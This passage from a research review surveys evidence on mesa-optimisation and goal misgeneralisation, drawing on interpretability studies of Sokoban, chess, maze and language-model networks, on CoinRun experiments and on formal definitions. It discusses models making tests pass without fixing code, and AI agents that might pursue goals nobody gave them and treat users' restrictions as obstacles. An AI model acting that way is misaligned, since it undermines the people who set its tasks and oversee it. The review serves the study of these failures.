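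On METR's scale, the same proportional increase in task length doesn't always mean the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The growth in horizon from GPT-5 to Mythos lies above this flat stretch, so the flat stretch can't explain that growth.

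Other doubts concern what METR's tasks leave out. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal data at OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark suggests. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR calls its own tasks "cleaner" than real work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. These omissions matter because Soares's argument was about a large, messy world where problems keep arising, and METR's tasks include only some of those problems.

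### What each side should have expected

Soares's view implied that models would get better at long tasks and at returning to a target after setbacks, and they have. But Christiano said in 2023 that language-model agents already did this, so the improvement isn't evidence against his view. More distinctively, Soares expects that as tasks get longer, models will keep pursuing targets nobody gave them and treat some of the restrictions people place on them as obstacles.

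Christiano should have expected models with horizons of many hours to keep planning for whatever goal the prompt contains, and to drop that goal when the prompt changes. He should also have expected any unwanted goal they pursue to be close to whatever earned reward in training, such as making a program pass its tests without fixing it. METR checks its runs for this sort of cheating and corrects the scores.

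Greenblatt's position depends on how the progress came about. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. By his own condition, his reassurance applies less well to these models than it did to the agents of 2023, though it would still partly apply if most of the rewards came after short periods of work. Kokotajlo should have expected more agent-like behaviour, with goals that are easy to read and replace at first but harder later.

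A longer time horizon fits all of these expectations, because METR gives the model its goal at the start of every task and measures whether the model achieves it. It doesn't measure what the model would do if the goal changed halfway through. An experimenter could test this by interrupting a long task with a new instruction, or by making the obstacle a rule the user has set, and seeing whether the model still works towards the old target.

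In 2023 one of Soares's critics gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that readers preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The two sides disagreed about the "tool-like" part but never settled on a way to measure it. One reply was that measuring it would take many more scientific insights. The critic answered that he only wanted a bet that people could judge, and suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers how strongly a system seemed to want things.

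## What has been found inside trained networks?

Asking researchers how strongly a system seems to want things would measure only how its behaviour strikes them. A more direct approach is to look for planning in the network's own calculations, and researchers have now done this for several trained networks, most of them small ones that play games. The 2019 definition suggests three questions to ask about each:

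- Does the network compare candidate actions or plans?
- Does it score them by an objective that it represents internally?
- Can that objective differ from the one used in training?

A network that does the first two is a mesa-optimiser, and the third question bears on its inner alignment.

### Reading and rewriting a plan

As a network processes an input, each layer produces numbers called activations and passes them on. To find out what they contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict something from the activations, such as the move the network will make ten turns later. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not be using it. To check whether it is, researchers change the activations and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They may set some activations to zero (ablation) or replace them with activations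 from a different input (patching).

A network can have a plan without having searched for it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) defines a plan as a sequence of future actions. Under its definitions, search also requires comparing several complete or partial plans. Finding a plan in a network is much easier than showing that the network selected it over another.

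### Two routes for one box

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. Much of the work on learned planning concerns a Sokoban network called DRC(3,3), whose design Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times before each move, and only 1.29 million parameters. Its developers gave it no model of the game and no planning procedure. It learned from a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, with a penalty of 0.1 for every step.

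Guez and colleagues found that giving the network six extra steps of computation before its first move raised its success rate by 4.7%. This looks like planning, but a large collection of heuristics might also benefit from the extra steps.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations inside a network of this design. For each square of the board, the probes predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still and compute for longer.

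To test whether the network used these routes, the researchers built levels with a short way and a long way to the same place. They then altered the activations so that the probes would predict that nothing would move along the short way and that the first step would be along the long one. After this change to the last layer, the agent took the long way 98.8% of the time and pushed a box the long way 80.6% of the time. With changes of a similar size based on untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. When the researchers used the trained probes to alter the first layer instead, the agent pushed a box the long way only 56.2% of the time.

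Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests in 2024 on much harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the direction the network had stored for a box, the box moved as intended 49.3% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any direction that didn't lead to an obvious dead end.

Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduces its reward. The stored plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers made the agent wait instead of circling, it then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of the levels. The agent seems to circle because this gives the network time to improve its plan before making a push it can't undo.

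None of this shows that the network compares plans. Bush and colleagues took examples of it abandoning a blocked route for a longer one as signs of evaluation, but this evidence was qualitative. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored estimate of each plan's value and didn't find one. They also found that the levels on which the network needed more thinking time were not those on which a standard search algorithm has to examine more positions. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search.

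A year later, some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found they could read the plan without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in a particular direction. They identified 59 "path channels" that store the future movements of boxes or of the agent. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing those of 37 randomly chosen path channels cut it by 41.3%.

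They could then follow how the network constructs a plan. Suppose a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down:

1. The network detects the box and the target in the image and activates the path channels on a few squares near each of them. Both routes begin to appear.
2. Learned weights extend each route a little at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target. Other weights let a route turn a corner.
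3. Targets and obstacles contribute negative numbers, which stop the routes from running on too far. If a route is blocked, the negative numbers spread back along it and erase it.
4. On the square where the box stands, "down" and "right" now suppress each other. "Down" is slightly stronger, so "right" fades away and the box goes down.

When the researchers cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. So this network represents two candidate routes and selects one, and we know which weights make the selection. The researchers found the same mechanism in four other networks they had trained independently.

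It is less clear that the network has an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues think the numbers in the path channels resemble a value function, an estimate of how good each action would be in a given situation. Targets raise the numbers, obstacles lower them, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. But the numbers don't reflect the penalty of 0.1 per step, which should make a longer route less valuable than a shorter one. The agent usually takes the shorter route anyway, because all routes grow at about the same speed and the shorter one tends to connect first. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

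They conclude that an agentic mesa-optimiser exists and that its learned values differ, harmlessly, from its training reward. The first claim is well supported if we accept Hubinger's suggestion on AXRP that the objective is whatever quantity steers the selection. The network also comes close to meeting Barnett's stricter requirement that an objective should be easy to extract. The second claim is weaker because the network's behaviour barely departs from what the reward favours. Its stored values leave out the step penalty, but the way routes grow largely makes up for this.

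The network's planning and its goal both seem to have carried over to unfamiliar boards. It trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4. The worry about inner alignment is that a network might plan skilfully for the wrong goal, but this result suggests that the network was still planning to get boxes onto targets.

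### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network, normally combines its network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied only the part of the network that proposes moves. This part has 109 million parameters and 15 layers, and is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any external search. Developers trained it to predict which moves a tree search would examine most, so training pushed it towards matching the results of a search.

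Jenner and colleagues chose about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning line, that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. They counted each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the starting player's second. For every puzzle, they made a slightly altered board on which the winning move worked less well. They then ran the network on the original board and replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board.

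Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. For most other squares the reduction was far smaller, averaging only 0.55 even for the most important of them in each puzzle. The network evidently uses information about the third move when it chooses the first.

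They also found one attention head that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information between positions, which here are the squares of the board. Setting one number in this head to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A probe identified the square where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

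Jenner and colleagues called this look-ahead rather than search because they had followed only one line of play and hadn't tested whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 positions in which the network was roughly evenly divided between two good first moves, each with its own continuation. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move, as we would expect if it compared the two lines. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, the player's fourth, though a probe could seldom identify it. He acknowledged that he couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

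Even if the network does weigh up lines of play, it doesn't always act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose at a given layer if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 "forgotten puzzles", for which a middle layer gave the correct move and the last layer replaced it with a wrong one. Of these puzzles, 45.6% had a winning line that ended in checkmate.

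Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on these puzzles and found that look-ahead was still working. Future moves were present in the activations and affected the probability of the correct move. But 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its last layers gave more weight to keeping its own king safe and reducing the opponent's threats. When the researchers altered the activations to reduce the weight given to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change raised the success rate from 88.6% to 92.4%, though the network failed some puzzles it had previously solved.

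Leela's network also estimates who is winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the correct move better than the position after the move it chose, so comparing the two estimates would have given the right move. An objective of a sort therefore exists inside the network, but the last layer doesn't use it to choose the move.

The training objective doesn't explain these errors either. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that generates Leela's training data on the forgotten puzzles. On average, it devoted 93.1% of its effort to the correct move, so the network would have learned to play that move if these positions had come up in training. They think the network learned a preference for safe moves from ordinary games, where such moves are usually sensible, and applies it to positions where they aren't.

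In reply to his critics, Barnett described an agent whose search works properly but which chooses wrongly because of something outside the search. Leela is a real network with much the same fault. Someone who found its look-ahead and examined nothing else would predict the wrong move in thousands of puzzles.

### Cheese or corner

An earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), examined a network known to pursue the wrong goal in some situations. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right-hand corner. When the experimenters put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

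Mini and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverge. They used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese, with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of the three, the straight-line distance to the cheese from the square where the paths diverge, affected the agent's choice even when they controlled for how far the agent would have to walk.

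If the agent were planning an efficient route, its behaviour should depend on walking distance, since it can't go through walls. The effect of straight-line distance fits better with a learned response to nearby cheese. This effect doesn't rule out planning, because a planner could also have an odd preference for cheese that looks close. Mini and colleagues did not look for a mechanism that compares routes.

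They did find where the network keeps track of the cheese. About halfway through the network, 11 of its 128 channels were most active at the cheese's location. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place.

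Changing just one of the 32,768 activations in that layer often sent the agent to a different part of the maze. This didn't always work, and moving the real cheese worked better, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese. The researchers also measured how the activations changed when cheese was present, and subtracted that difference from the activations in mazes with cheese. The agent then tended to ignore the cheese. Adding the difference instead did not make the agent more likely to seek the cheese.

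Mini and colleagues concluded that the maze network has several goals, which depend on the context. If goals are something inside a system, as Mikulik thought, a stored location that the agent steers towards could well be part of a goal. But storing the cheese's location isn't the same as scoring plans by whether they reach it. Researchers have traced how target squares affect the Sokoban network's choice between two routes, but nobody has done this for the maze network. We therefore know that the maze network's behaviour can depart from the training objective, but we don't know whether it has a mesa-objective that differs from the training objective.

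### Rhymes and sums

The evidence for language models is more mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Before starting the second line, the model activated representations of words that could end that line. After a first line ending in "grab it", these included "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit".

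The model therefore had more than one candidate and adapted the rest of the line to the one it used. This is a short plan, and we can't tell from the experiment whether the model scored the candidates by anything we would call an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues contrast work of this kind with their own analysis of the Sokoban network's weights. The explanations of Claude are based on the effects of interventions and apply only to the prompts the researchers tested, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input.

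*Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) classifies individual neurons by the simple rules they follow. One neuron, for example, responds when the result of a calculation is in the range from 4 to 6, and it makes answers such as "5" more likely. According to Sandmann and colleagues' summary of the finding, many rules of this kind together produce the answer, without a general method such as adding digits and carrying.

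This finding is a good example of competence without search, and it somewhat supports the critics who expected gradient descent to produce large bundles of heuristics. But carrying digits, like Gaussian elimination, wouldn't involve search either, so the finding is stronger evidence against the idea that networks learn compact general methods than against mesa-optimisers.

### Gradient descent inside a prompt

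Another group of studies uses "mesa-optimisation" for a kind of learning that has little to do with acting in the world. If you give a language model a few examples of a task in its prompt, it can often do the task on a new case, even though its weights don't change. This is called in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that a transformer does this by running gradient descent within its layers to fit a small model to the examples.

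The simplest case is linear regression. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁) up to (xₙ, yₙ), and then a new input x_q. A learner could look for weights W that make the squared error on the examples small:

$$L(W)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert Wx_i-y_i\rVert^2$$

If W starts at zero, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives the prediction

$$\hat{y}_q=\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q)$$

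After one step of gradient descent from zero weights, a linear model's prediction for a new input is a sum of the example outputs, each weighted by how closely its input resembles the new one. A simplified attention layer, called linear self-attention, computes sums of this form. One such layer can therefore carry out one step of gradient descent, and several layers can carry out several steps.

In the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the output is twice the input, so the right answer for a new input of 3 is 6. With a step size of 0.1, the first step gives W = 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1, so the prediction is 3. The second step raises W to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5, and the third raises them to 1.75 and 5.25, so the prediction approaches 6.

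The 2022 study reported that training attention-only transformers does produce weights that match this construction. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extended the idea to models that predict the next item in a sequence and took the name "mesa-optimisation" from Hubinger and colleagues.

The name seemed to fit because, as in ordinary training, the candidates are settings of the weights W and the score is the error on the examples. The setting that the search arrives at determines the output. If the objective is whatever quantity steers the selection, the error on the examples qualifies. One could object that this objective isn't explicit, because the formula above gives a prediction without calculating L or writing down W.

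This objective concerns only the numbers in the prompt. The model isn't choosing actions, and a lower error doesn't require anything outside the prompt to change. The model starts again with new examples in each prompt. The inner objective can differ from the training objective in that a model might fit a straight line to data that follow a curve. It would then make bad predictions, but it wouldn't be working towards a rival outcome, as an agent does when it walks past the door to reach something red. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly say that fitting a regression in context doesn't amount to agentic behaviour.

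The finding is also narrower than the name suggests. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that a transformer learns to take one step of gradient descent on a least-squares problem if the training data satisfy a certain condition. It also proves that in general the trained transformer does not perform ordinary gradient descent on that problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review of open problems, describes the evidence as overwhelming for simple supervised learning tasks but very limited for more complex ones.

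### The three questions by study

All the game-playing networks are tiny by current standards, and the researchers chose games that reward planning. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the AI agents now in use appear to reason, but that whether they optimise a goal internally is unresolved.

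| Network and studies | Does it compare candidates? | Does it score them by a represented objective? | Can that objective differ from the training objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network (Bush and colleagues; Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024; Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025) | Yes, when routes compete | Arguably, by the strength of each route's activations | Slightly: it omits the cost of each step |
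| Leela without tree search (Jenner and colleagues; Cruz; Sandmann and colleagues) | Probably, between two lines of play | Not shown, and its last layer can go against its own estimate of who is winning | Unknown, though its caution can depart from the training target |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku writing couplets (Lindsey and colleagues) | It has several candidate words | Unknown | Unknown |
| Maze network (Mini and colleagues) | Not tested | It represents where the cheese is, but no score for plans is known | Its behaviour does, since it often heads for the corner |
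| Language models doing arithmetic (*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*) | No sign of it | No sign of it | Does not arise |
| Transformers fitting a regression in context (*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*; *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*) | Yes, by adjusting the weights of a small inner model | Yes, implicitly, by the error on the examples | Yes, but it concerns only the data in the prompt |

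## How can misgeneralisation be defined and tested without an optimiser?

We can watch the maze network walk past the cheese on its way to the corner, even though nobody knows whether it has a mesa-objective. Langosco and colleagues based their experiments on observations like this. They wanted a term that didn't depend on optimisation, and first used "objective robustness failure" before settling on "goal misgeneralisation", which Shah had proposed. Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin.

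### The coin at the end of the level

The agent starts at the left end of a CoinRun level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin, which ends the level. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it couldn't memorise a route.

In the test levels, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

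An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin may have influenced it. They also trained agents on mixtures of levels. When 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test.

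"Move right" and "go to the wall" both describe what the agent did. To choose between them, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time, which supports "move right".

The training algorithm also used a critic, a part of the network that estimates the reward still to come and so helps to adjust the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images they did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. So the critic and the policy had learned different proxies. Someone who treated the critic's estimates as the agent's objective would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

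Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment at the company Aligned AI and tested each agent on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Trained in the standard way | 59.13% |
| Trained to satisfy two guesses about the reward | 65.42% |
| Trained on one guess, which a person had picked | 71.70% |

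The standard agent beat the one that always moves right by only 3.63 percentage points, a gap that could easily come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. These percentages aren't comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

The last two rows of the table use the company's own method, ACE. An agent explored 50 of the new levels without reward, and ACE produced two guesses about what the training reward had been for, either reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. The results are a real improvement for a single bit of human feedback, but the method is proprietary, and its agents had practised on the new kind of level, which the standard agent hadn't.

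Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their agent collected nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so it seems to have hit the coin almost entirely by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level later found it wherever it was placed.

### Two ways to divide the problem

In 2021, members of the original CoinRun team compared two ways of framing failures like this one. In the objective-focused framing, from Hubinger and colleagues, we first need a base objective that would be right in every situation, and then a model that adopts it. In Shah's generalisation-focused framing, we first need the behaviour we want in training, and then acceptable behaviour everywhere else. This framing doesn't require us to describe the model's objective.

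Hubinger's 2020 terminology spells out the objective-focused framing:

- An objective is outer aligned if any model that performed optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, would be aiming at something acceptable to us. The data include whatever the model meets after training.
- A model is objective robust if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would also be acceptable by the standard of the base objective.
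- A model is capability robust if it performs well on its behavioural objective even in new situations.

A model with all three properties should do nothing we would judge bad. In a mesa-optimiser, inner alignment would be enough for objective robustness.

"Outer alignment" has a weaker meaning in the generalisation-focused framing. An objective is outer aligned if it produces the behaviour we want on the training distribution, regardless of what it would reward elsewhere.

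Suppose one developer rewards the CoinRun agent for touching the coin and another rewards it for reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels the agent does both at once, so both developers get the same agent, and it runs past the coin in the test. In Hubinger's terms, the first developer has an outer aligned objective but an agent that isn't objective robust. The second has an agent that does what its base objective rewards, but the objective is wrong. In Shah's framing, both objectives are outer aligned and both agents generalise badly.

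Shah's framing fits the way training works, because a reward can't affect a model in situations where the model never receives it. But Hubinger's terms preserve a difference that matters when the developers try to repair the agent. Adding levels with randomly placed coins helps only the developer who rewards the coin, because the other will go on rewarding the agent for running past it.

### Low reward from a capable agent

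To define goal misgeneralisation formally, Langosco and colleagues use the comparison between agents and devices. Let τ be a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one run. The observer again averages over all the descriptions of each kind to find how probable τ is:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\;p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d\in\Pi}\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)\;p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$$

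- $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions that the observer considers, and η_agt(R) is how plausible the observer finds each one in advance.
- p_agt(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce τ. A popular choice makes it proportional to exp(R(τ)), so that the probability rises steeply with the reward that τ collects.
- Π is the set of devices that the observer considers, and η_dev(d) and p_dev(τ | d) are the equivalents for a device d.

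A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if, in the test environment, it gets low reward and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories. The observer can then rank the reward functions by p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R) to infer which one the policy seems to be pursuing.

They checked this definition on paths through a 20-by-20 grid, using scripts that imitate different kinds of generalisation to generate the paths. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean better predictions.

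| What the scripted policy does | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders from a new starting point unless it meets the route it knows | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

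Only the policy that goes to the goal's old location counts as misgeneralising its goal. The policy that wanders also does badly, but it is better described as a device than as an agent pursuing a goal.

The definition does not require internal search, but it still relies on goals. It expresses the intentional stance in numbers, and the result depends on which goals and devices the observer lists, as with the thermostat. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to choose and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. For CoinRun, they relied on a plausible proxy and experiments such as the permeable wall.

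### What the model could have done

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would also apply outside reinforcement learning. They start with any learned function f_θ with parameters θ. Two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, may both score well on the training data but behave differently on the test data, as with the red doors.

Two more terms are used to identify failures that involve a goal. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it needs little tuning to do the task well there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning.

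Shah and colleagues give the definition in words, but we can also write it with sets. Let C be the tasks the model is capable of in the test setting, and G the goals its behaviour there is consistent with. If g* is the intended goal, goal misgeneralisation occurs when

$$g^*\in C,\qquad g^*\notin G,\qquad g'\in G\ \text{ for some other goal } g'$$

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the model could pursue the intended goal with a little tuning but does something else well instead. Langosco and colleagues don't require that the model could pursue the intended goal (g* ∈ C). Shah and colleagues added this condition to exclude models that can't do what we wanted.

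They say that the model need not represent a goal internally or want to pursue one. "Consistent with a goal" is their version of the intentional stance. To rule out trivial goals such as R_π, they look for a non-trivial task on which the model scores nearly as well as possible, but they leave the reader to judge what counts as non-trivial.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples uses an agent, built by other researchers, that has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated world in an order it doesn't know at first. In training, an expert bot sometimes visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the order. Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent kept following the bot and being penalised, although it could observe its own rewards, and did far worse than a random policy. When they instead turned the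 agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure and lowered its score much less.

Their language-model example uses Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The prompt included an instruction to give the answer once the value of every variable was known. It also included ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the model asks for the value of each unknown and then gives the answer. All ten examples had exactly two unknowns. Gopher generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns, but asked a needless question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering 8.

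Shah and colleagues describe Gopher's misgeneralised goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. This fits their definition, but the rule "ask a question, then answer" is just as short as the goal description, and the experiment doesn't show Gopher overcoming an obstacle to ask its question. Comparing descriptions of Gopher as an agent and as a device might well favour the device. The bot-following agent is a more convincing case of a goal because it has to find its way round obstacles.

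The definition also covers systems that do search. In another example, an assistant learns from Alice's past bookings how to score flights, then books the one with the highest score. Alice dislikes stops most, but she also dislikes night flights and high prices. She has often paid more or flown at night to avoid a stop, so her bookings also fit a score that rewards expensive night flights. If the assistant learns that score, it will choose the worst non-stop flight available. The assistant is close to a mesa-optimiser, except that its designers built in the step that compares flights.

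Later formal work still makes some use of objectives. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal misgeneralisation for an agent with a training objective U. The paper calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere, and proves that training in an environment with this ambiguity may result in goal misgeneralisation.

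### Was it the goal or the ability?

We could also say that the CoinRun agent lacks an ability, namely finding coins that aren't at the end of the level. One commenter on the 2021 comparison went the other way and suggested that every robustness failure could be a failure of the objective. It is hard to rule out either description if the only evidence for the objective is behaviour:

1. Suppose we infer the objective by assuming that the agent acts optimally. An agent that walks into walls is then perfect at walking into walls. No agent can ever fail at its own objective, so capability failures disappear.
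2. Suppose we allow for mistakes. We then have to decide which actions are mistakes, and behaviour alone can't tell us, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.
3. Suppose we use only the behaviour in training. Both "get the coin" and "move right" fit, so we can't say which of them the agent later fails at.
4. Suppose we measure capability by the base objective instead. An incapable agent will then usually seem to have a different objective as well, so every capability failure is also an objective failure.

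The CoinRun team accepted that there is no sharp boundary and proposed a spectrum, from models that become incompetent in new situations to models that stay fully competent at something unwanted. They placed their agent towards the competent end because it could still avoid obstacles and get through new levels. They found it more natural to say that it had learned to reach the end of the level than that it had failed to learn to find coins.

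Shah and colleagues' tuning test makes this judgement less subjective. If a small amount of extra training makes an agent seek the coin, the agent already had most of the ability it needed. But what counts as "a small amount" is also a matter of degree, so we can only use the test to place a model on the spectrum.

The learned goal can also be a matter of degree. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact but earn no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". Agents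 trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem.

The distinction is worth keeping even though it is imprecise, because a remedy for one kind of failure can make the other worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans using learned models of reward and of the outcomes of its actions. Improving its predictions of outcomes should reduce capability failures. But if its model of reward is biased, better predictions will make it more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. This argument is clearest for a system with separate parts for predicting and valuing outcomes, which is the kind the objective-focused framing describes best.

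### Finding the levels where a proxy fails

The developers of CoinRun agents can add randomly placed coins once they suspect that the coin's position matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way of training that should find such levels without anyone identifying the proxy first. It uses regret, the reward that a policy π misses in a level ℓ compared with the best possible policy:

$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell)$$

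Here V(π; ℓ) is the reward that π can expect in ℓ, discounted for delay.

Ordinary training aims to maximise average reward. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per level by finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training seldom finds the best policy, so if it can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the maximum average reward, it could produce this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that goal misgeneralisation is possible whenever the share of levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal is no larger than the shortfall in average reward at which training may stop. They don't estimate how likely misgeneralisation is under that condition.

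Minimax regret training instead aims to minimise the agent's worst-case regret. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, so an agent that ignores the cheese will soon be trained on many levels where the cheese is outside the corner. If training brings worst-case regret within a small amount ε of the minimum, the agent's average reward will be within ε of the best possible under any later mixture of the levels.

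In experiments with cheese in a maze, ordinary training needed about 10% of the levels to have the cheese away from the corner for the agent to learn to seek the cheese rather than the corner. Every regret-based method tested worked with 1%. The best version could edit levels and used the exact amount of reward available in each. It worked in all three test environments even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

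Real developers usually have to estimate the available reward from what the agent has achieved so far. With such estimates, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests maze. Chests were scarce in the levels that mattered, so the agent seldom did well there by luck, and the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing. Minimax regret also requires developers to be able to generate the relevant levels, and the reward must be correct in them. It would therefore have helped the developer who rewarded the coin, but not the one who rewarded reaching the right-hand end.

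Developers may notice the problem before any test if the policy is simple enough to read, though most neural networks are far too large for this. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes policies in the form of decision trees. One learned to reach a goal that was always in the top right-hand corner, with lava always in the same place. Its tree was enough to solve that exact environment but had evidently not captured the general task. Similarly, anyone who reads the program of Barnett's lander can see that it looks only for red ground.

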